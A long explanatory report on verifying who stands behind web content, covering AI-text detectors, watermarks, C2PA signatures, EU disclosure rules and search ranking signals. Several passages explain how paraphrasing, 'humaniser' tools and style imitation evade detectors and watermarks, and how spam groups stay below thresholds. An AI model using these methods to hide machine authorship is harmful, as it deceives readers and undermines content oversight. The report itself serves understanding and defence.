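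Some people who use false names are not after money, so losing a reputation matters even less to them. In October 2026 OpenAI reported that accounts originating in Iran had used ChatGPT to help place almost 100 articles under seven invented bylines in about a dozen outlets. OpenAI thought the activity looked like a paid influence campaign. One Florida publisher printed a column without verifying its author because it came from a think tank that regularly supplied him.

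Accountable publishers differed from the rest in how they responded. Business Insider searched its archive, the Sun-Times changed its rules, and the Ottawa Citizen, which had published Robson three times, now insists on meeting new opinion writers. TUAW's owner, by contrast, changed the names on the pages and carried on. Reputation seems to have done more to get mistakes corrected than to prevent them. That still helps readers, who are more likely to find an old error corrected on a hospital's page than on an anonymous site.

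The cases cannot show how often reputation works, because a list of scandals leaves out newspapers that turned down a cheap supplement for fear of embarrassment, as well as frauds that nobody has noticed.

The cases suggest that exposing deception depends on a small number of people. Apart from the reading list, mostly editors, journalists and researchers found the deception, and they found it through something outside the text. Their reports can be hidden too. *Spurious copyright claim sees second Press Gazette story removed from Google search* (Ponsford, 2026) describes a false copyright claim under American law that aimed to hide Press Gazette's reporting about Clickout Media. If a complaint can remove such a story from search results, a reader who looks up the site's owner may find nothing wrong.

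### What an identity check would catch

Identity checks would have stopped most of the invented and stolen names. Robson refused a video call with Türkiye Today. When the Ottawa Citizen asked to meet him, he cited emergency dental surgery and a family visit to France, then broke off contact. A phone call to the real Caroline Williams, on a number found independently, would have ended the fraud at Science. Checking the web address, or a signed record that only the real newspaper could produce, would expose a copied site.

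An identity check can't catch a bought name, because the buyer really does own the site. It can't catch a rented name either, because the host agreed to the arrangement, or a failure like the one at the Sun-Times, which happened at the real newspaper. The name is genuine in all three cases, so readers would need to know whether the owner has changed and whether anyone still checks the pages.

Even with freelance writers, confirming identity is only a first step, because a passport can prove a writer's name but not the accuracy of their work. The digital magazine Undark insisted on speaking to the author of an elaborate pitch about American conscripts in the Vietnam War. The caller was a real young woman, perhaps a child, who said she was in Pakistan and did not know the material in her own pitch. She had published articles elsewhere.

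The checks also burden honest people. Science's managing news editor now expects his staff to speak to writers by phone or video, and admits that this is "probably not a perfect system either". The Ottawa Citizen will consider opinion pieces only from writers who live in Ottawa or spend time there often, and who agree to be photographed with one of its journalists. Nature's features editor, Brendan Maher, said he now has to distrust anyone new who approaches him, and that this hurts people at the start of their careers most.

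## Can anyone check who stands behind a page?

Readers cannot video-call the author of every page they open, and a search engine cannot do so for billions of pages. Both need evidence that software can test or an obligation that a court can enforce. These could come from the page's wording, a signed claim, or a law that makes somebody responsible for the text.

### How a detector judges a text

An AI detector scores a text, and its user chooses the threshold above which the text counts as machine-generated. Some detectors base the score on perplexity, which measures how predictable the words are. A language model estimates the probability of each word given the words before it, and perplexity is one divided by the geometric average of those probabilities. If each word had a probability of one in four, the perplexity is 4, and if each had a probability of one in twenty, it is 20. Language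 models tend to generate likely words, so their text usually has a lower perplexity than human writing.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI, the detector GPTZero combines perplexity with "burstiness", which is how much predictability varies within a text. Pangram and Originality.ai are classifiers, programs trained on many examples of human and machine writing to tell them apart.

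The accuracy of AI-text detection depends heavily on the choice of product and threshold. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested detectors on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, ranging from novels to restaurant reviews, and on counterparts to each passage written by four language models. GPTZero, Originality.ai and Pangram each wrongly flagged at most 2.4% of the human passages in any genre and missed at most 7% of any model's passages. RoBERTa, a free open-source detector, wrongly flagged between 31% and 78% of the human passages, depending on the genre.

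These figures overstate the accuracy of all four detectors, because Jabarian and Imas chose the best threshold for each genre using the same passages they tested the detectors on. Pangram's best threshold was 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1 for novels. Raising a threshold reduces false accusations but lets more machine text through, so Jabarian and Imas recommend deciding first how many false accusations are acceptable. When they allowed a false accusation rate of one in 200, only Pangram still caught machine text reliably.

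### One writer against everyone else

Potthast thinks most detectors are built for the wrong task. Researchers who study authorship distinguish attribution from verification. In attribution, software has a short list of candidates, such as Shakespeare and Marlowe, and picks the one whose style is closest. In verification, it must decide whether one particular person wrote the text. Verification is harder because software can learn one writer's style from samples, but no sample can represent everybody else.

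One way to verify authorship is a method called Unmasking, which cuts two texts into chunks of 500 words and counts how often each chunk uses the 250 most frequent words, mostly ones like "the" and "of". A classifier learns to tell the two sets of chunks apart. The software then repeatedly removes the words that helped most and retrains the classifier. If the same person wrote both texts, accuracy should fall quickly, because only a few superficial differences separate them. Potthast's group was able to mislead the method by automatically replacing about 3% of the words.

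Most AI detectors learn a boundary between some human writers and some models, in the hope that it holds for all the others. Potthast would instead ask whether one particular model wrote a text. He suspects that detectors do well in tests partly because they pick up clues unrelated to style, such as leftover formatting or the topics in the test data. He also expects models to develop individual styles that are scattered among human ones. His group measured how varied the three-character sequences in a text are, and found that texts by OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o came close to human writing.

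Epoch AI's June 2026 tests allow a partial check of this argument. Epoch AI collected 495 passages of about 500 words by 99 published authors, all written before ChatGPT. It then had three recent models write passages on a shared set of topics, once from a prompt of a few words and once after reading five passages by an author whose style they had to imitate. It removed titles and headings so that detectors could not rely on format.

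| Test | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human passages wrongly flagged | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| AI passages missed, simple prompt | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| AI passages missed, imitating an author | 10% | 11% | 18% |

Two of the detectors made no errors on 495 passages by 99 writers they had presumably not been trained to recognise, which is better than Potthast's argument would suggest. That result is still compatible with a true error rate of about 0.6%, and these were practised, well-known writers. The imitation test supports him more, because detectors missed between 24% and 29% of imitated scientific writing, and Pangram missed 16 of the 33 scientific passages that Google's Gemini wrote. To produce such imitations, a site owner only has to paste a few pages by a good writer into the prompt. Newer models have come out since, so these rates may already be out of date.

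### What a flag is worth

The probability that a flagged page is machine-generated depends on both the detector's error rates and how common generated pages are. Graphite's *More Articles Are Now Created by AI Than Humans*, the predecessor of its 2026 study, reports both error rates for a detector made by the company Surfer, which correctly flagged 99.4% of 6,009 articles written by GPT-4o and wrongly flagged 4.2% of 15,894 articles from before ChatGPT.

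If half of 1,000 pages are machine-generated, the detector flags 497 of those 500 and 21 of the 500 human-written pages, so 96% of its flags are right. If only 50 pages are machine-generated, it flags nearly all of them but also 40 of the 950 human-written pages, so only 55% of its flags are right.

| Generated pages per 1,000 | Rightly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
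| 500 | 497 | 21 | 96% |
| 50 | 50 | 40 | 55% |
| 10 | 10 | 42 | 19% |

The last row is close to Pew's estimate that about 1% of pages on American government and university sites showed signs of AI authorship. If the detector made errors at the same rate there, four out of five flags would be false. A flag on a new site with no named owner would be much more likely to be correct.

Better detectors reduce the problem. In a 2026 study, Graphite found that Pangram, Copyleaks and GPTZero wrongly flagged 1.4% to 1.8% of older articles and missed 0.07% to 2% of generated ones. If 5% of pages are generated, 74% to 80% of the pages these detectors flag would be generated. The true share may be higher, because Graphite dated articles by their publication date but took the text from a 2026 archive, so some of the "human" articles may have been rewritten with AI since publication. That could explain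 why Pangram wrongly flagged 1.8% of Graphite's articles but none of Epoch AI's passages, most of which came from old copies.

Even a perfect detector would flag the hospital's leaflet if a model had drafted it, however carefully the pharmacist corrected the dose. Penalising flagged pages could even favour careless publishers, who can run their text through a "humaniser", a program that rewrites machine text to evade detectors, while a hospital is unlikely to do so. Jabarian and Imas found that one such program, StealthGPT, made GPTZero and Originality.ai less accurate, though Pangram still performed well.

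### Watermarks

A watermark is a hidden pattern that a model adds as it writes. In a common scheme, a secret key splits the vocabulary into two halves at every word, and the model slightly favours one half. In 200 words of ordinary text, about 100 come from the favoured halves, with a standard deviation of 7. A watermarked text might have 140, which would almost never happen by chance. Watermarks are weak evidence for short texts, because in a passage of 50 words the same preference gives 35 favoured words instead of 25, and about one in 300 ordinary passages would reach that.

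The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a voluntary code drafted by independent experts, commits AI companies to watermark free-form text of more than 200 tokens (words or parts of words). It notes that these watermarks may be less reliable than those in very long texts, and it lets companies restrict the detection tool to verified experts such as fact-checkers and researchers. It also states that detection from style alone is not yet mature enough to meet the law's requirements.

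Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft have signed this part of the code. Under the EU's AI Act, systems already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. But each company only has to offer a tool that finds its own marks. Someone who wants unmarked text can also run an open model without a watermark or use another program to paraphrase marked text. If a watermark survives, it shows which company's system produced the words, but not who reviewed them.

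### How a signed record works

A provenance record is signed data, attached to a file, about who or what made the file and how. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), which calls its records Content Credentials and describes their structure in a white paper (C2PA, 2025).

Suppose the hospital publishes its ibuprofen leaflet as a PDF, which can hold such a record. The software that produces the file first collects statements about it, called assertions. Two kinds are required. One lists what happened to the file, such as "created" or "edited", and can identify steps that an AI system carried out. The other contains a hash, a short string of characters calculated from the file's contents. Changing a single digit in a dose produces a completely different hash.

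The software then combines the assertions into a claim and signs it digitally. The signer creates the signature with a secret private key, and anyone can check it with the linked public key. A certification authority issues a certificate identifying the public key's owner, and C2PA publishes a list of the authorities it trusts. An independent service can add a time stamp so that the signature remains valid after the certificate expires.

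When a patient opens the leaflet in a program that supports the standard, the program recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It checks the signature with the public key and traces the certificate back to an authority on the list. If everything matches, it displays a badge. If somebody has altered the dose since the software signed the file, the hashes differ and the check fails.

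The signature normally belongs to the software or device, not the author. C2PA leaves people's identities out of the core standard to protect their privacy. An extension, the Creator Assertions Working Group's *Identity Assertion*, lets a named person or organisation add a separate signature to selected statements. The hospital could then sign the leaflet in its own name, and someone copying its website could not produce that signature without the hospital's private key.

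A valid record does not make the leaflet correct. The pharmacist could sign a wrong dose, and the check would confirm only that the dose had not changed since she signed it. C2PA says that provenance cannot show whether content is accurate, and that people can remove the records. It answers "Maybe" to the question of whether readers should distrust media without a record, because using the standard is optional.

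### Why plain text is a bad place for a signature

Plain text, such as a paragraph pasted into an email, has no separate place to store a record. C2PA's solution is to put the record in the text itself using Unicode, the standard that gives every character on a computer its own number. Unicode includes 256 invisible characters called variation selectors, which normally choose between different forms of the character before them. A byte also has 256 possible values, so software can write the whole record using one invisible character per byte. Copying and pasting all of the text then copies the record too.

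In *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, a paper for the committee that maintains Unicode, Constable and Hadley (2026) object that C2PA's scheme uses valid characters in a way the standard does not allow. The committee had already considered a proposal for invisible characters that would declare the use of AI. Its advisers replied that such information belongs in the formatting around a text, since hidden control characters can disrupt searching and display. Constable and Hadley accept that C2PA's design is unlikely to cause those problems.

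For readers, the more serious weakness is that the record is easy to lose. A short program can delete invisible characters, and retyping the text leaves them out. If a newspaper quotes one paragraph of the hospital's leaflet, the quotation will not match the hash of the whole leaflet. The Code of Practice treats free-form text as unable to carry such data at all, and accepts a watermark alone.

Web pages are easier to sign because a publisher can put the record in the page's HTML code. Version 2.4 of the standard provides for this, according to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, PyPI's description of a free software library. But the signature is not copied when a reader copies the text elsewhere.

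### Domains, audits and human-authored marks

The most widely used signed claim is the certificate behind a web address, which a browser checks when it opens a secure page. It is the same general type of certificate that C2PA uses. An ordinary one shows that the page comes from whoever currently controls the domain. It doesn't name the controller or show whether the domain has changed hands, so the buyers of The Hairpin's old address could get one as easily as its founders. Some domain endings give readers more information, such as .gov, which American government bodies have to prove their status to get.

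Certification authorities also sell certificates for which they check that a company legally exists. In 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll registered a company called Stripe, Inc in Kentucky and obtained such a certificate for it. Some browsers then displayed the same name for his site as for the well-known payments company. The certificate was accurate, but the name alone did not show visitors which of the two companies ran the site.

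The Journalism Trust Initiative, started by the press freedom group Reporters Without Borders, examines a news organisation's procedures. Outlets publish answers to questions about their ownership, income, editorial rules and corrections, and those that want a certificate pay an outside auditor to verify their answers. This is much closer to what the patient needs, because the auditor checks whether the outlet has a process for catching mistakes. But the certificate covers the organisation as a whole, and the audit can't show that somebody followed the process for a particular article. Most people who publish alone also can't afford certification.

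"Human-authored" certificates are about whether a person wrote a text, rather than who stands behind it. The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, lets authors register a book and use its "Human Authored" mark if they declare that a person wrote the text, apart from minor help such as spell-checking. The mark depends on the author's word. Even if the Guild could verify every declaration, the mark would not show that a book is accurate, and a hospital that had corrected an AI model's draft could not use it.

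| Evidence | Who vouches for it | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain certificate | A certification authority | The page comes from whoever now controls the address | Who that is, and who controlled it before |
| C2PA record | The software, backed by a certification authority | The file is unchanged since signing | Whether it is accurate, and usually who wrote it |
| Journalism Trust Initiative certificate | An outside auditor | The outlet has rules for editing and corrections | Whether anyone applied them to this article |
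| "Human Authored" mark | The author | The author says a person wrote the text | Whether that is true, and whether anyone checked the facts |

### The European rule that rewards checking

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(4) of the AI Act has required organisations and professionals to disclose that they used AI to generate or alter text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has both undergone human review or editorial control and been published under the editorial responsibility of a person or organisation, who is then legally responsible for the publication.

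The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) state that someone with relevant knowledge must examine the substance of the text and that the review must include fact-checking. Correcting grammar, having another AI system review the text or merely having an editorial policy is not enough. The exception no longer applies if someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the review. The name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility should be easy to find on the site. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

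The rule could spare careful publishers the trust they lose by labelling their use of AI. The hospital can leave out the label once the pharmacist has checked the leaflet, while the anonymous site has to add one. If publishers obeyed the rule, the label would mean that nobody has checked the text, which is roughly what readers already seem to think.

The rule covers text about public health, which counts as a matter of public interest, and the guidelines give the example of a lifestyle article comparing diets for a disease. It probably wouldn't cover the 290,000 posts on the linked recipe sites, because most recipes are not matters for public debate and publishers don't have to label text they published before August 2026. It also doesn't cover a news summary that a chatbot writes for a single user.

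The penalties are heavier for large publishers. The maximum fine is 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, but small and medium-sized businesses face the lower of the two. An anonymous site with a turnover of 100,000 euros can therefore be fined at most 3,000 euros. If labelling its pages cost it 4% of its income, or 4,000 euros a year, the owner would save money by ignoring the rule, even if a fine were certain. Authorities have other powers, but they first have to find the owner.

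The Code of Practice, published in June 2026, sets out how publishers can comply. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories must write down who holds editorial responsibility and how they organise reviews, but they don't have to document the review of each text. This greatly reduces paperwork, but an inspector may find a sound policy without any evidence that someone read a particular page.

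By 18 November 2026, 219 organisations had signed the code's section on labelling, according to the European Commission (2026). They include Lufthansa, the jeweller Bulgari, the National Bank of Romania and several Greek and Lithuanian news sites. An owner who wants to remain unknown won't sign, so the code mostly binds companies that already had a reputation to protect. Anonymous sites will change only if authorities pursue them.

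### Naming the owner and answering for harm

Other laws require a website to say who runs it, whether or not its owner uses AI. An EU directive from 2000 requires businesses that offer online services to publish their name, address and contact details. Germany's stricter version, the *Impressum*, also requires sites with journalistic content to name a responsible person with an address, and competitors can sue businesses over a missing notice. France lets non-professional publishers stay anonymous to the public if they have given their identity to the site's host. The United States has no general requirement of this kind.

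These laws give readers a quick test, since a German health site without an *Impressum* is probably breaking the law. But a site can easily pass the test by giving a false name. The *Impressum* helps only if someone looks up the company or writes to the address, which few readers will do for a question about painkillers. A search engine could do this with less effort, because it would need to check each site only once.

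Defamation law gives publishers a strong reason to check claims that could harm someone's reputation. A person or company harmed by a false statement can sue the publisher, and repeating somebody else's words is generally no excuse. A site owner who posts a model's false claim that a named surgeon killed a patient would probably be liable. If the owner is anonymous, the surgeon can ask a court to order the hosting company to reveal the owner's name. In England, a website operator has a defence if someone else wrote the defamatory post, but can lose it by ignoring a complaint when the victim cannot identify the author.

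A false statement about ibuprofen damages no one's reputation, however, and courts have been reluctant to make publishers pay readers who act on bad information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms. An American appeals court held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's contents. In 2021, the EU's Court of Justice considered the case of a reader who suffered a toxic skin reaction after an Austrian newspaper mistakenly advised applying grated horseradish to painful joints for two to five hours instead of minutes. The court held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, although other rules on liability could still apply.

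A hospital has stricter duties to its patients than a newspaper has to its readers, so a mistake in a hospital leaflet probably carries more legal risk. For most other publishers, the law protects the people they write about much better than the people who read them. These publishers therefore risk a lawsuit if they get a story about Mr V. the businessman wrong, but face very little legal risk if they print the wrong dose of a medicine.

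### What naming costs people who need to hide

Some writers have good reasons to hide their names. A nurse who describes unsafe staffing may lose her job, and a woman who writes about leaving a violent partner may be found. They often know things that nobody is willing to say under their own name. An *Impressum* rule may require a blogger who works from home to publish her home address.

American courts have given anonymous writers strong protection. In 1988 Margaret McIntyre handed out leaflets against a school tax in Ohio, some of them signed only "concerned parents and tax payers". The state fined her $100 because its law required a name on campaign material. The Supreme Court sided with her in 1995, reasoning that people may have legitimate reasons to stay anonymous, including fear of retaliation, and that free speech includes an author's choice to do so.

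The case against anonymity is that it also protects the owner of thousands of unread health articles. Evidence from the Swedish forum Flashback favours naming people too, but the researchers counted links in posts and could not count the posts that people decided not to write.

Accountability may require that the public know a name, or only that someone can reach the person responsible. The European rules mostly require only the second. The Commission lets a publisher name a company or a function, such as the editor-in-chief, so the writer of a reviewed article can stay anonymous. The watermarking duty concerns how a text was produced, not who wrote it, so the guidelines discourage processing information about the creator, according to the trade publication PPC Land. C2PA describes a human rights group that removes a witness's identity from the record of a video of police violence while the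 rest of the record remains verifiable.

Leaving the name with an intermediary, as France allows, is a reasonable compromise if the intermediary is trustworthy. Such data can leak, as Flashback's members discovered. A host may be careless or a government may demand its files, and a writer in danger cannot make an exposed name secret again.

The nurse is safest with a newspaper that knows who she is, checks her account and publishes it under its own name. If no newspaper wants the story and she publishes it on her own new site, she will face the same distrust as any other newcomer.

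## How does a search engine turn trust in a source into a ranking?

At first, no other site links to the nurse's new site. The hospital's site has accumulated links from universities, newspapers and government pages over decades. Counting these links requires no knowledge of kidneys or staffing, and search engines have used them to estimate a page's standing since the late 1990s.

### Links as votes

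Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who founded Google, worked out PageRank while they were students at Stanford University. It treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page that has many votes itself. Picture someone who clicks at random. With probability α, usually 0.85, she follows one of the links on the page in front of her, and otherwise she jumps to any page on the web, each as likely as the next. A page's PageRank is the share of her time that she spends there in the long run. In symbols,

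r = αTr + (1 − α)u.

The vector r lists the scores, and u gives each of the N pages the same share, 1/N. T is a table of the links. Its entry for pages p and q is 1 divided by the number of links on q if q links to p, and 0 otherwise. Each page's vote is therefore split equally among the pages it links to.

Suppose the web has five pages. A links to B and C, B links to C, and D and E link only to each other. C links to no other page, and the calculation ignores the score C would have passed on, so the pages' scores do not add up to 1.

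Random jumps give every page 0.15 ÷ 5 = 0.03. No page links to A, so it stays there. B also gets half of A's vote, for a score of 0.03 + 0.85 × 0.03 ÷ 2, or about 0.04. C gets the other half of A's vote and all of B's, and ends up with about 0.08. D and E pass their scores back and forth, so each must satisfy x = 0.03 + 0.85x, which gives 0.20.

Two pages that nobody else recommends therefore rank highest, with two and a half times C's score. Anyone can build such a pair, or a ring of a thousand pages, in an afternoon. Google says that after its founders published their paper on PageRank in 1999, spammers tried to manipulate the system by paying each other for links.

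### Votes that start from sites people have checked

Zoltán Gyöngyi, Hector Garcia-Molina and Jan Pedersen proposed a remedy in *Combating Web Spam with TrustRank* (2004). People inspect a small number of sites, and trust flows outwards from the ones they approve:

t = αTt + (1 − α)d.

Here t lists the trust scores, and T and α are the same as before. The only change is that d replaces the equal shares in u. The entries of d divide a total of 1 among the approved sites, known as seeds, and are 0 for every other page, so whenever the random reader jumps, it now lands on a seed.

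If A is the only seed, it gets 0.15. B gets 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 2, or about 0.06. C gets the same amount from A and another 0.05 from B, about 0.12 in all. No path of links leads from A to D or E, so they get nothing.

| Page | Links from | PageRank | TrustRank, seeded at A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| B | A | 0.04 | 0.06 |
| C | A and B | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| D | E | 0.20 | 0 |
| E | D | 0.20 | 0 |

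The method assumes that good sites seldom link to bad ones, and a few exceptions can do a lot of damage. If the owner of B sells a single link to D, B splits its trust between C and D. D and E then pass the trust they receive back and forth, and D's score rises to 0.098 while C's falls to 0.091.

Gyöngyi and colleagues tested TrustRank on 31 million sites from the search engine AltaVista. They examined about 1,250 candidates and kept 178 as seeds, requiring that an identifiable organisation, such as a government body, university or company, control what each site published. They reasoned that such sites were less likely to degrade in the short run. This made accountable authorship a condition for being a seed nearly two decades before ChatGPT. The highest-scoring sites included much less spam under TrustRank than under PageRank.

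The nurse's site would also score zero, the same as D and E, until it gets a link from a site that already has some trust.

Google has not documented any use of TrustRank, but it uses a similar method. A patent it obtained in 2015 describes ranking pages by their distance, along links, from a set of trusted seed pages. In 2025 the US Justice Department's lawyers interviewed Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer, for their antitrust case against the company. According to their notes, Kim described PageRank as a signal of distance from a known good source, and as an input to a quality score that depends largely on the site and much less on the query. He had started the quality team about seventeen years earlier, when "content farms" were paying students 50 cents an article to write thousands of articles on every topic.

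### Scoring a site by its facts

Links show that people have noticed a site, but a gossip magazine can have plenty of them. In *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015), Xin Luna Dong and colleagues at Google tried to measure accuracy directly. They used software that turns sentences into three-part facts, such as "Barack Obama, nationality, USA", and applied their method to 2.8 billion of these facts to estimate the trustworthiness of 119 million pages.

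Nobody has a complete list of true facts to check the pages against, so the method estimates which facts are true and how accurate each source is at the same time. It starts with a guess at each source's accuracy, uses those guesses to estimate which facts are probably true, re-estimates each source's accuracy from the facts it got right, and repeats. The extraction programs often misread pages, so the method also has to determine whether a strange fact is the page's mistake or the software's.

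Accurate sources get more weight in this process. Suppose sites disagree about the year a hospital opened, and there are ten equally likely wrong answers besides the right one. A site with accuracy a multiplies the odds of its answer by 10a ÷ (1 − a), which is 90 for a site that is right 90% of the time and 15 for one that is right 60% of the time. If two of the better sites give one year and three of the weaker sites give another, the odds are 90 × 90 = 8,100 against 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375. The first year has about a 71% chance of being right.

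If a fourth weak site gives the second year, the odds for that year rise to 50,625 and the first year's chance of being right drops to 14%. This change is correct if the fourth site looked the year up, and badly wrong if it copied one of the others. Dong and colleagues knew that sites copy each other and left detecting copies to later work. Sites that all asked the same language model would be even harder to detect, because their wording differs.

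The factual accuracy scores had almost no correlation with PageRank across 2,000 randomly sampled sites. Of fifteen popular gossip sites, fourteen were in the top 15% by PageRank, but all fifteen were in the bottom half by factual accuracy. Some obscure sites had low PageRank but high accuracy. A measure like this could help a nurse who knows her subject but whose site has few links pointing to it.

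It would help her only if her knowledge fitted the three-part form. "Ibuprofen, type, painkiller" fits, but a warning about taking ibuprofen with ramipril when your kidneys are weak does not fit easily. Sites can also score well on trivial facts. A language model probably gets nearly all the common facts right, so an article nobody had read could score very well and still contain one dangerous error. Google said at the time that the work was research and that it had no specific plans to use it in its products.

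### The author's photograph

Between 2011 and 2014 Google tried to tie search results to individual writers. An author added a piece of code, rel="author", to link her article to her Google profile, and the profile had to link back to the site. The two-way link kept strangers from crediting their pages to her profile. Google then displayed her name and often her photograph beside the result.

In *The New Digital Age* (2013), Eric Schmidt, then Google's chairman, and Jared Cohen predicted that search engines would rank content from verified profiles above other content, so anonymous writers might lose readers. Google instead removed author photographs from its results in June 2014 and the rest of the authorship feature that August. Announcing the August change, John Mueller wrote that the authorship information had been less useful to readers than Google had hoped and could distract them from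 the results. In Google's tests, removing it did not generally reduce visits to sites.

The consultancy Stone Temple looked at 500 authors on 150 large media sites and found that 70% had made no attempt to connect their articles to a profile. Setting up the connection took some technical skill, and search marketers had more of that skill and more to gain than newspaper reporters. The signal therefore reflected who had the skill and incentive to set it up.

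The markup might have exposed the owner of TUAW, who could not have made Christina Warren's real profile link to his site. It would not have exposed Margaux Blanchard, because whoever invented her could have opened a profile too. In a statement on AI content, Google (2023) advises publishers to consider accurate bylines wherever readers might ask who wrote something, and adds that crediting an AI as the author is probably not the best way to disclose its use. Google does not promise a better ranking for following this advice.

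### What the human raters do

Google wants to reward experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trustworthiness, which it abbreviates as E-E-A-T. Google (2022) added experience to recognise people who have used a product or visited a place. For example, someone preparing a tax return needs an expert, but someone choosing tax software may learn more from a person who has struggled with it. Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* gives a health site with content from doctors, produced by a medical institution, as an example of a site that does well.

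The guidelines are for quality raters, who judge search results on Google's behalf. Raters often compare Google's current results for a query side by side with those from a version it is considering. Google states that their ratings "don't directly influence ranking".

Suppose engineers try a change that ranks health pages lower if they come from sites with no identifiable owner. Raters compare the old and new results for a sample of queries and mostly prefer the new ones, so Google adopts the change. It affects many thousands of sites that no rater has seen. But if a rater gives the anonymous ibuprofen article the lowest possible mark, its ranking doesn't change.

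The March 2024 guidelines include an example of how raters should look beyond the page itself. According to Search Engine Roundtable, the example was an article about moving babies from breast milk to whole milk. The site's stated purpose was to help parents make informed decisions, but its terms of use said that an AI had partly written "some articles" and that these might contain errors. Nobody could tell which articles, so the guidelines gave the page the lowest rating for E-E-A-T. Raters could reach that rating only because the owner had disclosed the use of AI, and other owners could leave that out.

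A rater can spend several minutes reading a site's terms of use, but software has to sort hundreds of billions of pages, by Google's estimate, in a fraction of a second, so it needs measurable substitutes for trust. Google does not publish its list of these signals, though it has named PageRank as the best known of those it uses for authoritativeness. PageRank uses links, which makes sense because a link from a university, for example, depends on somebody other than the site's owner.

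Google explains in its guide to ranking systems that these systems work mainly on individual pages but also use site-wide signals and classifiers, so a page can rank low on a good site or high on a poor one. Google said in 2023 that its systems put even more weight on signals of reliability for health, civic and financial topics. The hospital should therefore have a larger advantage over the anonymous site in a search about ibuprofen than in a search for a pancake recipe.

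Trust is only one factor in ranking. A hospital's page about parking won't help a patient with a medical question, however trustworthy the hospital is. Google's *How results are automatically generated* says that when pages are otherwise about equal, ones that load quickly and work on a phone may rank higher. Location also matters, so someone in Chicago who searches for "football" will mostly see results about American football and the Chicago Bears.

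### Rules for generated pages

Google decided not to treat machine-generated text as an offence, and in a February 2023 statement, ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, it promised to reward quality "however it is produced". It compared machine-generated text with the flood of cheap articles by human writers about ten years earlier, when nobody had suggested banning human writing. Its spam rules still prohibited using automation mainly to manipulate rankings, but automation could also be useful, as in weather forecasts and sports scores.

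In March 2024 Google replaced its rule on automatically generated spam with a broader one against "scaled content abuse". It covers pages mass-produced mainly to manipulate rankings rather than to help users, whether by software, people or both. According to *SlopShape* (2026), a study of generated text on company blogs, platforms like Google adopted such policies because software cannot reliably detect machine text once someone has reworded it. Under the new rule, Google has to judge a page's purpose but doesn't have to prove how the page was made.

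Two companion rules cover the misuse of a site's established reputation. One forbids buying an expired domain mainly to exploit its old reputation with low-value pages, which fits what happened to The Hairpin. The other forbids hosting a third party's pages mainly to exploit the host's ranking, and it might have applied to the product reviews at Sports Illustrated. Neither clearly covers a company that buys a publication that is still running and fills it with generated articles, so Google would have to rely on the rule about scale.

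Google enforces its policies with automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers, and offending sites may rank lower or disappear from the results. For a publisher with a valuable name, that can be a heavier loss than a newspaper exposé, and it can happen without any reader noticing a mistake. A throwaway site loses much less. If Google made new sites wait so long for visitors that a replacement for the anonymous site was worth only 10,000 euros, its owner would stand to lose 10,200 euros instead of 500, still far less than the 500,000 saved by skipping the checks.

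None of these rules requires anyone to check the facts, but on 1 October 2026 Google advised sites that use generative AI to do so. It explained that language models predict likely words instead of looking facts up, and called it "critical to manually factcheck and review all AI-generated content" before publishing. Rijo (2026), in *Google tells sites to manually factcheck all AI content before publishing*, notes that the advice also covers page titles, the short descriptions in search results, and the text attached to images.

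This is advice, and Google announced no ranking change with it. Schwartz (2026) reports in *Google Updates AI Content Guidelines* that Google said it was updating the documentation to match what its staff were already telling developers at events. Google also has no obvious way to enforce the advice. At most, its systems can look for signs that checking was unlikely, such as a small site publishing thousands of articles a week.

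In November 2026 Google gathered its explanations of ranking in one place. The new pages describe how Google tests changes and set out principles, such as putting users first and applying the same approach to all types of results. Starting with the December 2026 core update, Google gives site owners advance notice of significant updates. Site owners can report problems under a hashtag for each update, but Schwartz (2026), in *Google Search Ranking Hub, New Ranking Principles*, points out that these reports help engineers find systemic faults and are not appeals for individual sites. Southern (2026), in *Google Documents Advance Notice For Significant Ranking Updates*, also mentions a new appeal route in the United Kingdom. Careful publishers now get more warning of updates, but the principles are too general for a publisher that loses visitors to work out which signal lowered its ranking.

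The latest change concerns Discover, the feed of articles that Google suggests to people who have not typed a query. Google said on a slide at an event in Zurich on 4 December 2026 that Discover had "aligned to Search signals that precisely target AI slop" ("slop" usually means careless generated material). A year earlier, Google had described Discover as having minimal alignment with search ranking (Schwartz, 2026, *Google Discover Combats AI Slop With Search Signals*). The slides also showed a check that filters out policy violations and low-quality content before a page is eligible (Southern, 2026, *Google Brings Search's AI Slop Signals To Discover*). It is not known what the signals measure or how often they penalise careful publishers by mistake.

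### Spam that looks harmless one item at a time

*Scalable Detection of Adversarial Synthetic Slop and Coordinated Media Abuse*, a paper by Mathur, Liu and colleagues at Google, explains why judging items one by one does not work well against generated spam. The paper attracted attention among search marketers in June 2026, although it is about online video, not web pages. It describes groups that run many accounts and use generative AI to produce many variations of the same material. Because no two items match, a filter that compares new uploads with known spam misses them. The groups also keep adjusting their output so that each item stays just below the threshold for a violation.

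Their system therefore looks for groups of accounts. One part finds accounts that one person or script probably controls, using technical data such as the timing of activity and how the accounts use Google's programming interfaces. Another part looks for signs of synthetic content, including scripts that follow the same template. The system picks out groups that score high on both. A language model then makes a judgement from a summary of each channel's videos and upload rhythm. It acts on clear cases automatically and passes doubtful ones to human reviewers.

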